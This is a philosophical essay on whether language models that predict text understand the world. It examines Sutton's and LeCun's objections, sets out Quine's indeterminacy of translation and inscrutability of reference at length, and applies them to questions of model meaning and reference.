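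Krishnan trained small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, to predict combinations of a few wave equations and cellular automata, which are rows of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. He considers the results evidence that networks approximate instead of finding the underlying rules, and he cites a similar experiment with planetary orbits. But small networks trained briefly on one kind of data are a weak guide to what large ones learn from a wide range of text. Krishnan also says that models do sometimes find the generating rule when they see enough different "slices of the world," though he thinks this is neither easy nor usual. In a footnote, he adds that a network's failure to learn the law of gravity in ordinary training doesn't show that it could not represent the law.

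Astronomy also offers a reply to Krishnan, because it shows that a false theory that predicts well can contain much of the true structure without its users recognizing it. If the planets moved in perfect circles around the sun, the position of Mars as seen from Earth would be its position relative to the sun minus Earth's, which is exactly the sum of two circular motions. The epicycle that astronomers gave Mars was really Earth's own orbit, which they attributed to Mars because they thought Earth stood still. That is why the epicycles of Mars, Jupiter and Saturn all kept pace with the sun, a coincidence that the old theory never explained.

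Greater accuracy also helped to expose the error. Around 1600 Johannes Kepler found that his best circular orbit for Mars missed some observations by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full moon, and this led him to ellipses. He could have added more circles instead, but each one needs its own size and speed, which makes the description longer. This is Sutskever's argument from compression. It works if training favors short descriptions strongly enough, but a network with hundreds of billions of weights has room for a very long description.

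Even so, the comparison shows that prediction can be accurate without a causal model. Newton's laws can be used to work out where Mars would go if something knocked it off course, or how a newly discovered comet will move, but circles fitted to the path of Mars can't. If a network's knowledge is like those circles, testing it on more text like its training data will not reveal this.

### Sutton and LeCun: prediction without action

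In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview, Patel suggested that a system would have to build a world model to imitate trillions of tokens of internet text. Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning who won the 2024 Turing Award, rejected the claim outright, saying that language models are "mimicking things that have a model of the world: people." In his view, the models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

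Patel objected that one can ask a model what a user is likely to say next. Sutton agreed that it would answer well, but he didn't count the answer as a prediction in the full sense, because the model would not change if the user said something different from what it predicted. Patel then asked whether next-token prediction didn't already involve making a guess and updating on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is an action, what the model should say, rather than what the world does in response.

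Sutton's reply fits a deployed chatbot better than a base model in training. A model trained on log loss clearly learns from surprise, but its weights normally stay fixed once a company deploys it. It can still take account of what it reads in the conversation, and Patel pointed out that models solving a math problem sometimes notice a mistaken approach and start again. Sutton said mathematics is different because it involves working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas we have to learn from experience how the physical world behaves.

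Sutton's contrast between what people say and what happens is also too sharp. The findings in a medical case report depend on the patient's disease as well as on how the doctor writes, just as the results section of a scientific paper depends on what happened in the experiment. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* also uses doctors' writing to make Yudkowsky's point about the difficulty of prediction. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* accepts that the approach Sutton prefers, continual learning through contact with the world, might be better, but objects that he doesn't use words in their ordinary senses.

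Sutton's point about action remains. Kulveit makes a milder version of it in *32* (Filan, 2024), an interview about an extension of predictive coding in which brains also act to make their predictions come true. If you move your hand, what you see changes at once. A base model in training receives tokens as its sensory input but does nothing that affects them. Kulveit treats this as a "strange edge case" of the same kind of system, not as proof that the model understands nothing. He notes that a deployed model does affect the world, since people post its answers online or act on them, but the results return to its training slowly, if at all.

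Sutton has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that keep learning from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they argue that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's model of it will always be rough and need continual correction. Sutton now puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. In that interview he mostly objects that they stop learning, but they could still have learned a good deal about the world before they stopped.

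Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, thinks text is the wrong place to start. In their 2022 essay *AI and the Limits of Language*, he and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued that language captures only a small part of what people know, and that a system trained on language alone will never come close to human intelligence. In a position paper the same year, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun proposed systems that learn from video and other sensory data. Their world model would use the present state of their surroundings and a possible action to predict an abstract summary of the next state, leaving out unpredictable details such as the movement of every leaf on a tree. When LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, he said his new company would build systems that understand the physical world and can remember, reason and plan.

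LeCun's main claim doesn't directly contradict Sutskever's. If people know things about balance or grip that never affect what anyone writes, a system could predict text perfectly without knowing them. It would have a good model of whatever shapes text but be unable to carry a tray.

LeCun separately argues that a model is more likely to make a mistake the longer it writes. As a commenter on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* explains the argument, training tests a model on contexts that people wrote, but when generating text it has to continue from its own words. If each token has a probability e of being a mistake, the chance that n tokens contain none is (1 − e)^n. At one mistake per thousand tokens, a 1,000-token passage has a 37 percent chance of containing no mistakes. Halving the error rate only doubles the length of passage that has the same chance.

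The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that one mistake ruins everything after it. Other commenters replied that models can find and fix their own errors, as people do when they reread a draft. The models Patel described did this when they abandoned a mistaken approach. The formula gives the chance that a passage contains no mistakes, which is a much stricter standard than reaching the right answer in the end.

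## Quine's argument that behaviour does not fix meaning

The octopus in Bender and Koller's story hears messages but can't see the islands they are about. The philosopher W. V. Quine imagined a listener with far more evidence, a linguist living among people whose language no outsider knows. She sees what they see, watches what they do and may ask them as many questions as she likes. Quine argued that even this evidence would not settle what their words mean, because several incompatible translations would fit it equally well.

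Quine thought there was no fact about which translation was right, not just that the linguist could never be sure which one was. He first set out the argument in full in *Word and Object* (1960) and went on revising it for three decades. He approached meaning through translation because a correct translation of a sentence means the same as the original. If no fact makes one translation correct and its rivals wrong, sentences don't have the definite meanings we suppose translators find.

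### Radical translation

In radical translation, a linguist translates a language with no dictionary or interpreter and without knowing any related language, so she can rely only on what reaches the speakers' senses and how they behave. By contrast, a translator from Hungarian can use existing dictionaries, and an English speaker can guess some Frisian from the similar words.

The linguist starts with remarks about things happening in front of her. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "Gavagai," and she writes down "Rabbit" as a guess. She can't learn much more just by listening. Suppose the language has three one-word sentences that mean "Animal," "White" and "Rabbit." Someone who sees a white rabbit will say only one of them at a time, so she won't find out that he would have agreed to the other two. She has to say the sentences to him herself, in different situations, and see whether he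 agrees.

For that, she needs to recognize yes and no. Suppose people answer her questions with "Evet" or "Yok." She can repeat their statements back to them. People usually agree with what they have just said, so if they mostly answer "Evet," the word probably means yes. If her later work goes badly, she may have to drop this guess and start again.

She can now look for what Quine called the stimulus meaning of a sentence, which consists of all the stimulations that would prompt a speaker to assent to it and all those that would prompt him to dissent. A stimulation is a pattern of input to the senses, such as the changing light that reaches the eyes over a few seconds. Quine defined stimulus meaning in terms of stimulations instead of rabbits because a convincing fake rabbit would prompt the same answer as a real one.

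The word "prompt" matters in this definition because a speaker may assent regardless of what is in front of him. If he believes that someone is away tracking a giraffe, for example, he will agree all day that this is so. Quine therefore put a stimulation on the assent side only if the speaker would say no after some other stimulation and then switch to yes on receiving this one.

Stimulus meaning is a poor guide to what many sentences mean. Two people looking at the same face may give different answers to "Bachelor?" because they know different things about the man. Even "Gavagai" has this problem to some extent. Quine imagined a local fly that people associate with rabbits, so someone who saw the fly near a movement in the grass might say yes to "Gavagai?" when the linguist would not have said "Rabbit." Quine saw no principled way to say how much of such a habit belongs to the word's meaning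 and how much is knowledge about rabbits.

This least affects what Quine called "observation sentences." *Pursuit of Truth* (Quine, 1992) defines them as sentences that are true on some occasions and false on others, and on which speakers "can agree outright on witnessing the occasion." Its examples include "It's raining" and "That's a rabbit."

The linguist can translate observation sentences with no more than the usual uncertainty of science. She can also identify the word for "not," which turns sentences that people accept into sentences they reject and vice versa, and the word for "and," which makes a compound that people accept exactly when they accept both parts. To go further, she has to divide what she hears into words, then guess English equivalents for those words and for the grammar that joins them. Quine called these guesses analytical hypotheses. Together they form a manual that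 translates every sentence of the language, including countless sentences that she can't check against any particular scene.

### What "gavagai" refers to

People assent to the sentence "Gavagai" when they see a rabbit, but it does not follow that the word "gavagai" refers to rabbits. Whenever a rabbit is in view, so are an undetached part of a rabbit (such as an ear still attached), a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and a portion of the scattered object made up of all the world's rabbits. A linguist can't tell by pointing which of these the word refers to, since anyone who points at a rabbit also points at the others.

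She could point at the ear, then at the foot, and ask, "Is this the same gavagai as that?" A yes would seem to show that gavagais are whole rabbits, because the ear and the foot are different parts. But she has to ask in the speaker's language, so she must already have decided which of its expressions means "is the same as." Call that expression "blik." A rival linguist could translate it differently:

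| Translation of "gavagai" | Translation of "blik" | What the question means | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| rabbit | is the same as | Is this rabbit the same as that rabbit? | Yes |
| undetached rabbit part | belongs to the same animal as | Does this rabbit part belong to the same animal as that one? | Yes |

The speaker's yes fits both translations. Counting doesn't help either, because under the rival translation the speaker's number words can count the animals that the parts belong to. The expressions for "same," "one" and "another" and any plural endings depend on each other, so a translator can offset a change in how she translates one by changing the others. Once the linguist has settled how to translate them all, her questions do show whether gavagais are rabbits, but Quine argues that the speakers' behavior left her free to translate them differently.

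Quine's essay "Ontological Relativity" (1968) gives an example from a real language. The Japanese for "five oxen" combines a numeral, a classifier used for animals and a noun. The classifier can be read as part of the numeral, so that the noun refers to individual oxen. It can also be read like "head" in "five head of cattle," with the noun meaning "cattle." The whole phrase means the same either way. Quine's thesis of the inscrutability of reference is that nothing settles which objects a speaker's words stand for, even when the truth of every sentence is settled. In *On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation* (1970), he thought such cases left "little room for debate" about this thesis.

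### Shifting every word at once

Finding odd readings such as "rabbit part" takes some ingenuity. *Proxy Functions and Inscrutability of Reference* (Reynolds, 1994) describes Quine's favorite argument for inscrutability, which gives a general method for producing them. A proxy function assigns each object exactly one proxy, which may be the object itself, and no two objects share a proxy. Each name then refers to the proxy of whatever it used to name, and each predicate becomes true of the proxies of the things it used to be true of.

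Ana, Ben and Clara are 190, 160 and 180 centimeters tall. If anyone over 175 centimeters counts as tall, "tall" is true of Ana and Clara. In this example, Ben is Ana's proxy, Clara is Ben's and Ana is Clara's. Under the shifted interpretation, the name "Ana" refers to Ben, "Ben" refers to Clara and "Clara" refers to Ana. The predicate "tall" is now true of Ben, who is Ana's proxy, and of Ana, who is Clara's.

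| Sentence | Usual interpretation: "tall" is true of Ana and Clara | Shifted interpretation: "tall" is true of Ben and Ana |
|---|---|---|
| "Ana is tall" | About Ana: true | About Ben: true |
| "Ben is tall" | About Ben: false | About Clara: false |
| "Clara is tall" | About Clara: true | About Ana: true |

This works for any names and predicates. Write f(x) for the proxy of x, P for the set of things that a predicate was originally true of and P* for the shifted set. By definition,

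f(x) is in P* exactly when x is in P.

The shifted sentence "Ana is tall" is true when f(Ana) is in P*, which happens exactly when Ana is in P, the original condition. Since each simple sentence keeps its truth value, so do sentences built from them with "not" and "and." "Everyone is tall" keeps its truth value too, because the three proxies are the same three people. Relations shift in the same way. "Ana is taller than Ben" is now about Ben and Clara, and it remains true because the shifted relation holds between two people's proxies whenever the original relation holds between the people themselves.

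Looking at Ben, who is only 160 centimeters tall, would not reveal the shift. Under the new interpretation, "tall" means being the proxy of a tall person, and Ben meets that condition because of Ana's height. People still have to look at Ana to decide whether to agree that "Ana is tall." Asking them whom they mean by "Ana" doesn't help either, because the same shift applies to the words of their answer.

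Quine suggested a more extreme proxy function for physical objects, which maps each object to the whole universe apart from it. *Ontological relativity II* (2019), a course handout, applies this to "Harry is tall." The name then refers to everything except Harry, and the sentence is still true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*, he came to think that such considerations amount to a "trivial proof" that reference is indeterminate.

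Reynolds replies that two interpretations can agree on every truth value without being equally good translations. In his example, the proxy of London is Mount Everest. The shifted version of "London is foggy" is then "Everest is the proxy of something foggy." If Reynolds became convinced that Everest had never existed, he would still accept the ordinary sentence but would reject the shifted one. The shifted sentence also implies that Everest exists, which the ordinary sentence doesn't mention.

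A defender can answer Reynolds's first point by making London its own proxy if there is no Everest, but the extra implications remain. His objection casts doubt on the step from equal truth values to equal evidence, not on the mathematical result. Someone could also claim that something besides the pattern of true sentences connects the name "London" to London, such as the history of how people came to use the name.

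### Two translators with the same physics

In his 1970 paper, Quine complained that readers had mistaken "gavagai" for the basis of his whole view and hoped to refute him by solving the puzzle. As a complete sentence, "Gavagai" has a good translation. The indeterminacy of translation is a stronger thesis than inscrutability. It says that whole sentences can have incompatible translations, perhaps one true and one false, with no fact about which is right. Quine now argued for the stronger thesis from physics.

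Quine began with underdetermination, where several theories fit all possible evidence. He thought that incompatible physical theories could agree with every true observation sentence about every place and time, including those where nobody was present to look. Philosophers often illustrate this with a case from geometry in which surveyors find that the circumference of a large circle is more than 2π times its radius. According to theory A, space is curved and measuring rods keep their length. According to theory B, space is flat, but rods shrink as they move outward, so more of them fit around the edge. Given the right law of shrinkage, A and B predict the same result for every measurement.

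Suppose two translators, who both accept A, meet a physicist who speaks an unknown language. They agree on how to translate his observation sentences. To translate his theoretical sentences they need analytical hypotheses, which Quine thought were ultimately justified by giving the right translations of the observation sentences. One translator concludes that the physicist believes A, and the other that he believes B. The first may translate one of his sentences as "Space is curved", while the second translates it as "Rods shrink as they move outward." Both translators think the first statement is true and the second false, so they disagree about whether the physicist is right.

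Simplicity might decide between the translations. Crediting the physicist with B might allow shorter ones, or both theories might require such clumsy translations that it would be better to credit him with neither. But Quine thought A and B might also work about equally well. Experiments couldn't then settle the choice, because the theories predict the same results. Asking the physicist about his theory wouldn't settle it either, because he would answer in his own language and each translator would interpret the answers differently. The choice would depend on which translation someone happened to think of first.

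How much indeterminacy the argument implies depends on how much of physics one thinks observation leaves open. Quine addressed it to people who already accepted some underdetermination. Those who think only the most speculative theories are underdetermined have to accept indeterminacy only for those theories, but Quine himself thought both extended to ordinary statements about ordinary objects.

Quine also discussed an example from mathematics, due to Gilbert Harman. Set theorists have identified the natural numbers with sets in more than one way. In John von Neumann's version, each number is the set of all smaller numbers, so 3 is a member of 5. In Ernst Zermelo's version, each number after zero contains only the number just before it, so the only member of 5 is 4. Both versions give the right results in arithmetic, yet "3 is a member of 5" is true in one and false in the other. The choice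 of what the words refer to therefore changes whether a whole sentence is true. Quine accepted Harman's caution that the sentence is nonsense outside set theory, so the example doesn't show that the same thing happens in everyday language.

### Why Quine thought there was no fact to discover

The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that Quine had described ordinary underdetermination. Every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, he argued, and physicists don't conclude that there are no facts about electrons, so linguists shouldn't conclude that there are no facts about meaning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* quotes Quine's reply that Chomsky had "missed" the distinction between underdetermination and indeterminacy, not dismissed it.

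The distinction shows up once we choose a theory of nature. If we accept A, we hold that space is curved and that B is false. Quine did not think underdetermination cast doubt on this, because he recognized no standpoint outside our best science from which to judge it. Now suppose that A gives us the position and motion of every particle, including those in the physicist's brain. According to Quine, both translations of the physicist's theory would still fit everything we knew, so accepting A would not settle what the physicist means.

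Moore, in *The Underdetermination/Indeterminacy Distinction and the Analytic/Synthetic Distinction*, explains the difference using two kinds of equivalence. Two accounts are empirically equivalent if they are compatible with the same possible evidence, and physically equivalent if they are compatible with the same distributions of fundamental physical states. A and B are empirically but not physically equivalent. Quine claimed that rival translations can be physically equivalent and still contradict each other.

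To conclude from this that there is "no fact of the matter," Quine needed his physicalism. He held that nothing happens in the world, not even a thought, without some change in microphysical states. For example, the motion of a gas's molecules fixes its temperature. If all the physical facts together do not fix which translation is correct, a physicalist of Quine's kind concludes that there is no fact about which one is correct.

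Quine's behaviorism gave him a reason to think that the physical facts fail to fix meaning. People learn a language from what others say and do in circumstances that everyone can observe, so he thought meaning could include only what shows up there. He agreed that a bilingual person's way of matching sentences between the two languages must be somewhere in the nerves. But another bilingual could match them differently and still speak each language in exactly the same way. In Quine's view the problem was "not one of hidden facts" that brain research might uncover.

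Critics have attacked both assumptions. Yoes sets out the complaint that indeterminacy is hardly surprising if one starts from behaviorism. Elsewhere Quine accepted that theoretical terms can be justified by their role in a whole theory, so it is unclear why "meaning" and "synonymous" can't be justified the same way. Dolan (1967) pointed out that all of the evidence may settle a theory that part of it leaves open.

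Soames (1999), in *The Indeterminacy of Translation and the Inscrutability of Reference*, separates Quine's behaviorist argument for indeterminacy from his physicalist one. He rejects the first partly because meaning also depends on history, including how people introduced a word and how today's speakers are connected to them. On the second, he agrees with the philosopher Michael Friedman that Quine never gave a compelling argument that the physical facts do not determine translation.

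Quine's argument has a serious gap. He found the evidence a field linguist could gather insufficient to fix meaning, but the physical facts also include centuries of contact between rabbits and people who talked about them. A defender of Quine can answer that every encounter with a rabbit was also an encounter with rabbit parts and rabbit stages. History might therefore rule out many strange readings and still leave more than one.

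McGinn, in *Determinacy of Translation*, gives a version of Chomsky's objection. We could imagine that some newly observed electrons have a positive charge, but we dismiss the idea because we assume that nature is uniform. McGinn thinks we should likewise assume that other people, who have the same needs and senses as we do, mean the same kinds of things. Quine had no objection to translators working this way, but he denied that they thereby discover a fact about what people mean. The comparison with electrons doesn't answer him, because he agreed that there are facts about electrons.

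### Can the structure of a language rule out odd readings?

Gareth Evans argued that the way predicates combine can show what a speaker's words apply to. Suppose the linguist and a speaker are looking at a brown rabbit with one white foot. If "gavagai" refers to rabbit parts, the foot is a white gavagai. But the speaker rejects "White gavagai" and accepts it only when the whole rabbit is white. Jerry Fodor also tried to rule out the strange translations, by asking more complex questions.

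The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard defend Quine by arguing that a translator can always make further adjustments. For example, "white" might mean "part of a white animal" whenever it appears with "gavagai." The result may be complicated and unnatural, but they think nothing in the speaker's behavior rules it out. Critics can reply that people learn the word "white" once and then apply it to many new things, which is hard to explain if the translation manual needs a separate rule for each combination. This counts heavily against translating "gavagai" as "rabbit part."

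It doesn't count against proxy functions, which leave the grammar unchanged and give each word one new interpretation that works in every sentence. Under such a function, "white" is true of the proxies of white things, whatever word it appears with. If the usual interpretation accounts for a pattern in how words combine, so does the new one.

A critic therefore needs something other than linguistic structure to rule out the shifted interpretation. The critic could argue that the proxies don't help explain what people say. People call Ana tall because they have seen Ana, and the shifted interpretation brings in Ben for no apparent reason. Hilary Putnam's related argument about reference and David Lewis's reply that words refer to the more natural candidates raise similar considerations.

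### Does the argument from physics stand on its own?

Robert Kirk objected that the argument from physics depends on the conclusion of the argument about "gavagai." The translators are free to choose between A and B only if a correct translation has to match observation sentences and nothing more. If so, the translation of theoretical sentences is already indeterminate, and underdetermination in physics adds nothing to the argument. If correct translation requires more, the additional facts might show that the physicist believes A.

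A defender can answer that the physics illustrates how whole translations could conflict, which the "gavagai" example did not do, but this doesn't justify the assumption that only observation sentences matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar objection, that a translation should also preserve connections between sentences, such as when people who accept one are more likely to accept another. If the physicist's reasoning followed the connections in A and not those in B, that would be evidence that he believed A. Nobody has shown that two translations could preserve all of these connections and still conflict.

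Quine became more cautious in some of his late work, where he called the indeterminacy of whole sentences a "conjecture." He also came to consider it an open question whether our complete theory of the world has an equally successful rival that we could not turn into it by reinterpreting its terms. The geometrical example is not such a rival, because redefining "length" turns the theory of shrinking rods into the theory of curved space. The two translators may therefore disagree less than they appear to.

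### What we ourselves mean

Quine also applied his conclusions to speakers of the same language, and to our own words. We normally assume that a neighbor's "rabbit" means what ours does, but he thought a perverse and ingenious person could translate the neighbor's English differently and still fit everything the neighbor would ever say.

John Searle found this absurd. He knew that by "rabbit" he meant rabbits and not rabbit parts, and he didn't need to watch his own behavior to find out. He thought that if behaviorism implies there is no difference between the two meanings, we should reject behaviorism.

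Quine could agree that "rabbit" refers to rabbits, which is trivially true for an English speaker. But that statement is itself in English, so reinterpreting "rabbit" and "refers" throughout the language also reinterprets the statement, and it remains true. Quine also rejected the view of communication that Searle's objection relies on, in which a speaker has a definite meaning in mind and conveys it to a listener. Searle thinks any theory must accommodate the fact that he knows what he means, but Quine treats a report of that knowledge as one more utterance to interpret. Anyone more certain of what they mean than of behaviorism therefore has a good reason to side with Searle.

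Quine accepted that translation works. He judged communication by such things as "smoothness of conversation" and how well people can predict each other's reactions, and by that standard translators succeed all the time. He claimed only that more than one way of translating might succeed. He thought linguists had good practical reasons to prefer "rabbit". They expect people to have a short word for something so conspicuous, and they assume the language is simple enough for children to learn. They also avoid translations that attribute absurd beliefs to the speakers, a policy Donald Davidson later developed as the principle of charity.

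Bostrom (1995), in *Understanding Quine's Theses of Indeterminacy*, quotes Quine's claim that there is nothing more to the meanings of sentences than what "these fumbling procedures can come up with." Bostrom objects that Quine never says exactly what counts as evidence that a translation is correct, which leaves the thesis vague. He finds no good argument for or against the indeterminacy of translation. He guesses that indeterminacy comes in degrees and that the degree is probably not very high.

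## The indeterminacy objection applied to language models

Sutskever told Patel that a system has to understand the reality behind a token to predict it well. If Quine was right, everything people say and do fits more than one account of what their words are about, so it is unclear which reality a predictor of those words could have understood. Few published works use Quine's argument directly against Sutskever's, so part of the objection is reconstructed here from papers that cite Quine for other purposes or raise similar problems without citing him.

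A base model has fewer kinds of evidence than Quine's linguist. She can see the rabbit and question the speaker, whereas the model is trained only on text. It gets far more text than she could collect in a lifetime, and much of it describes the circumstances in which people spoke. The model can learn, for example, that characters in stories shout "Rabbit!" when a rabbit runs past, but the words "when a rabbit runs past" also need interpreting.

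In Quine's terms, no sentence has a stimulus meaning for a text-only model, because no light or sound reaches it. A model that also accepts photographs is closer to the linguist's position, since a user can show it a picture and ask whether there is a rabbit. This gives the model some of the linguist's evidence, but Quine thought that even all of that evidence could not determine a single correct translation.

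Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, come close to stating the objection with a thought experiment. They imagine that the people whose writing trained the model spoke English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the statistics of the text were the same, they argue, the model would plausibly end up with the same weights. The log loss depends only on the tokens in the text and the probabilities the network gives them, not on what the words mean. If two communities wrote the same documents, any given setting of the weights would have the same loss on both sets. Two training runs with the same starting weights and the same order of documents would then produce identical networks.

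The requirement that the statistics stay the same is hard to meet. If English* differed from English only in that "rabbit" meant carrots, its speakers would write about peeling rabbits, and the network would learn something different. The text would stay the same only if the meanings of many other words changed to match, as they do under Quine's proxy functions. How far real text allows less contrived shifts is partly an empirical question, and attempts to translate between languages without any translated texts provide some evidence.

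### Three versions of the objection

In Quine's thought experiment, a language model can be either the linguist, who works out what people's words are about, or the speaker, whose words we have to interpret.

If the model takes the linguist's role, the objection is that text does not settle what reality it describes. This can happen when different worlds would produce the same text. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) retells Hilary Putnam's story of Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is a compound called XYZ instead of H2O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have written the same things about "water." A predictor trained on their writing could reach zero divergence without any information about which liquid they drank. This is a gap in premise 2 of the prediction argument, that text carries a great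 deal of information about what produced it. But the gap is ordinary underdetermination, and more text would close it, because chemists on the two planets would eventually publish different results.

One world can also allow several readings of the same text. A proxy function reinterprets "Ana is tall" as a sentence about Ben, but the same people still wrote the same sentences for the same reasons, and no later discovery will show which reading is correct. It therefore becomes doubtful whether the network's internal states stand for Ana and her height or for Ben and whatever "is tall" means under the reinterpretation. Premise 7, that a system with a causal model understands the reality that produced the text, assumes that this question has an answer.

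If the model is treated as the speaker, the objection concerns what its own words refer to. When it writes "Rabbits eat grass," perhaps nothing determines whether "rabbits" refers to rabbits. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) use the gavagai story to raise this kind of doubt in *Concept Alignment*. They ask whether words mean the same when ChatGPT uses them as when a friend does, and they argue that skill with a language does not guarantee shared concepts. The first six premises do not mention what a model's output refers to, so the doubt affects only premise 7, and only if understanding a subject requires having words that refer to it.

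The remaining version of the objection concerns which theory we should attribute to the model. Suppose a model correctly answers every question about measuring rods and large circles. Two interpreters could still disagree, as Quine's two translators do, with one saying the model has learned that space is curved and the other saying it has learned that rods shrink. Their disagreement bears on premises 4 and 6, which say that the model's internal states track the generating process and amount to a causal model.

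It does them little damage, though. The two theories agree about every measurement, including those made after someone moves the rods. Whichever theory we credit the model with, it gives the same answers to "what if" questions about anything observable, so its functional understanding doesn't depend on the choice. A skeptic would need a rival interpretation on which the model gives all the same answers without having a causal model, perhaps because it has stored them in a list. That is a claim about how the network works, and researchers can check it by looking inside the network, which Quine's translators couldn't do with the physicist.

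### Problems that more evidence would solve

Researchers who bring Quine into discussions of AI often have in mind a milder problem than his, one that more evidence could resolve. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, describes an image classifier that learned to treat snow as the sign of a wolf because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow. He says the inscrutability of reference arises for the machine just as it does for the linguist with "gavagai." Rane and colleagues use the same example to show that a person and a machine can share a label without sharing a concept. But one photograph of a wolf on grass would expose the classifier's error, whereas no photograph would show whether "wolf" refers to wolves or to undetached parts of wolves.

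*Intercepting the Kangaroo* (2026) turns Quine's problem into an experiment. The researchers invent two vocabularies that divide things up in incompatible ways and give each to a language model, which acts as the native speaker. A scripted learner then tries to translate between them. Because the researchers invented the vocabularies, they know the right answer for every word, unlike a field linguist. In their version of indeterminacy, two guesses about a word agree on every scene the learner has seen and differ only on unseen ones. This is useful to test, but the experiment has right answers by design, and Quine's rival translations would agree on the unseen scenes too.

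*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) comes closer to Quine's claim by describing indeterminacy as non-identifiability, the statistical term for cases where different underlying quantities would produce the same observations. Non-identifiability is still weaker than what Quine claims, because a quantity that no data could reveal may still have a true value.

### What every reading has in common

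Suppose a network has learned from text that Ana is taller than Clara and Clara is taller than Ben. It has three internal states, one for each person, and some way of ordering them. On the shifted reading, the states stand for Ben, Ana and Clara instead, and "taller than" stands for the shifted relation. But the network still has three states in the same order, and its predictions and loss are the same. The objection therefore casts doubt only on the step from internal structure to one determinate reality, not on the argument that accurate prediction requires some such structure (premises 3 to 5).

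How much that leaves depends on how much we learn about something by knowing its structure. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Newman pointed out that any collection with enough members can be arranged in any structure, so knowing that the world has a certain structure tells us little more than how many things it contains. For example, any three people can be matched one-to-one with three states in a row, which gives the people the same order as the states.

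Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, replies that the match is not so easy to obtain for language models, because the measure of distance between a network's internal vectors is fixed and nobody can rearrange them at will. He adds that world models consist, by definition, of interpretable relations. His point about distance is a good one when there is a second fixed set of distances to compare, such as those between a vision system's representations of pictures, since thousands of distances would be unlikely to agree by chance. But a proxy function that shifted the interpretations of both systems together would preserve the agreement, so the agreement can't show which objects either system represents. His point about interpretable relations begs the question against Quine, because calling a relation interpretable assumes that we know how to interpret it.

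Hattiangadi and Schoubye make a similar point about the word "and." On the conceptual-role account that Piantadosi and Hill defend, a model means "and" by a word if it uses the word according to the right rules, such as inferring A from "A and B." Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that an electronic AND gate follows the same pattern. Its output is high only when both inputs are high, whether the voltages stand for truth and falsehood or for nothing at all. The objection can be taken further. If high voltage stands for "false" instead of "true," the same gate computes "or," because its output is then false only when both inputs are. The voltages alone don't determine whether the gate computes "and" or "or," so something outside the gate has to.

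### People are in the same position

Quine thought his argument applied to our neighbors and to ourselves, so if it shows that language models don't understand, it shows that nobody does. But people clearly have functional understanding, since they draw new conclusions and answer "what if" questions, so functional understanding must be compatible with indeterminate reference. A defender of Sutskever can accept everything Quine said and reply that a good enough predictor would grasp reality as definitely as people do. The defender must then give up the claim that prediction singles out one reality more definitely than people's words do.

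This reply works only against the indeterminacy that remains after all the evidence has been considered. A model trained on text alone also lacks evidence that people have. Quine thought the linguist could translate observation sentences fairly well because she and the speaker react to the same rabbit. A base model's probabilities depend on the text it receives, not on whether a rabbit is present. One can therefore hold that people and models share Quine's problem, and that models have the additional problem of missing evidence.

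Mandelkern and Linzen offer a thought experiment that makes this further problem look less serious. Izzy has lived since birth in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen, connected to his brainwaves, on which he can read and write text. In time he sends sensible messages such as "Get me out of here!" and repeats things he has read about mathematicians. They presume that most people would say he had joined our community of speakers and could refer to things he had never seen. Izzy differs from a language model in that he has a human brain and apparently wants to get out. But if that judgment about him is right, lack of sensory contact does not by itself prevent words from referring.

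Searle, who was certain that he meant rabbits by "rabbit," could reject Quine's conclusion about people and still doubt that models mean anything. He would then need to support that doubt with a difference between people and models, and could no longer rely on the inscrutability of reference.

### Does a word's history fix its reference?

Externalists hold that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's mind, including how the word reached the speaker. Mandelkern and Linzen use this view to argue that a language model's words may refer. Suppose that Luke, a student, has read only one sentence about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, and it wrongly credits him with Kurt Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. If Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, even though his only information fits Gödel. The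 name refers to Peano because a chain of speakers links Luke's use of it back to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in sand would not have referred to anyone, because no such chain would link their marks to Peano.

The text that trains a model has such a history too. Critics say that a model receives only forms, and that forms alone can't fix reference. Mandelkern and Linzen answer that people have already used those forms to refer, whether or not the model has any access to that history. They don't claim to have proved that the model's words refer. That depends on whether the model counts as a member of our speech community, and perhaps on whether it can intend, at least implicitly, to use words as the community does.

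Saul Kripke, who developed this account of names, thought that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it as the previous speaker did. If you hear of Napoleon and give the name to your pet aardvark, you have started a new use. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, assumes that models have no intentions and argues that they don't need any. On his reading, a speaker needs the intention only when first learning a name, to keep later uses in line with earlier ones. After that, the name keeps referring unless the speaker decides to use it differently. Training also keeps a model's use of a name in line with its sources' use, so Koch thinks it can take the place of the intention.

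Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, rejects this argument but accepts its conclusion. Koch says developers build models to use words just as their sources do, and Green points out how different the uses are. For example, a person can call a beach ball red while looking at it, and Koch doesn't credit models with the sophistication to apologize or give warnings. Koch could reply that he needs only reference to carry over, not everything people do with words.

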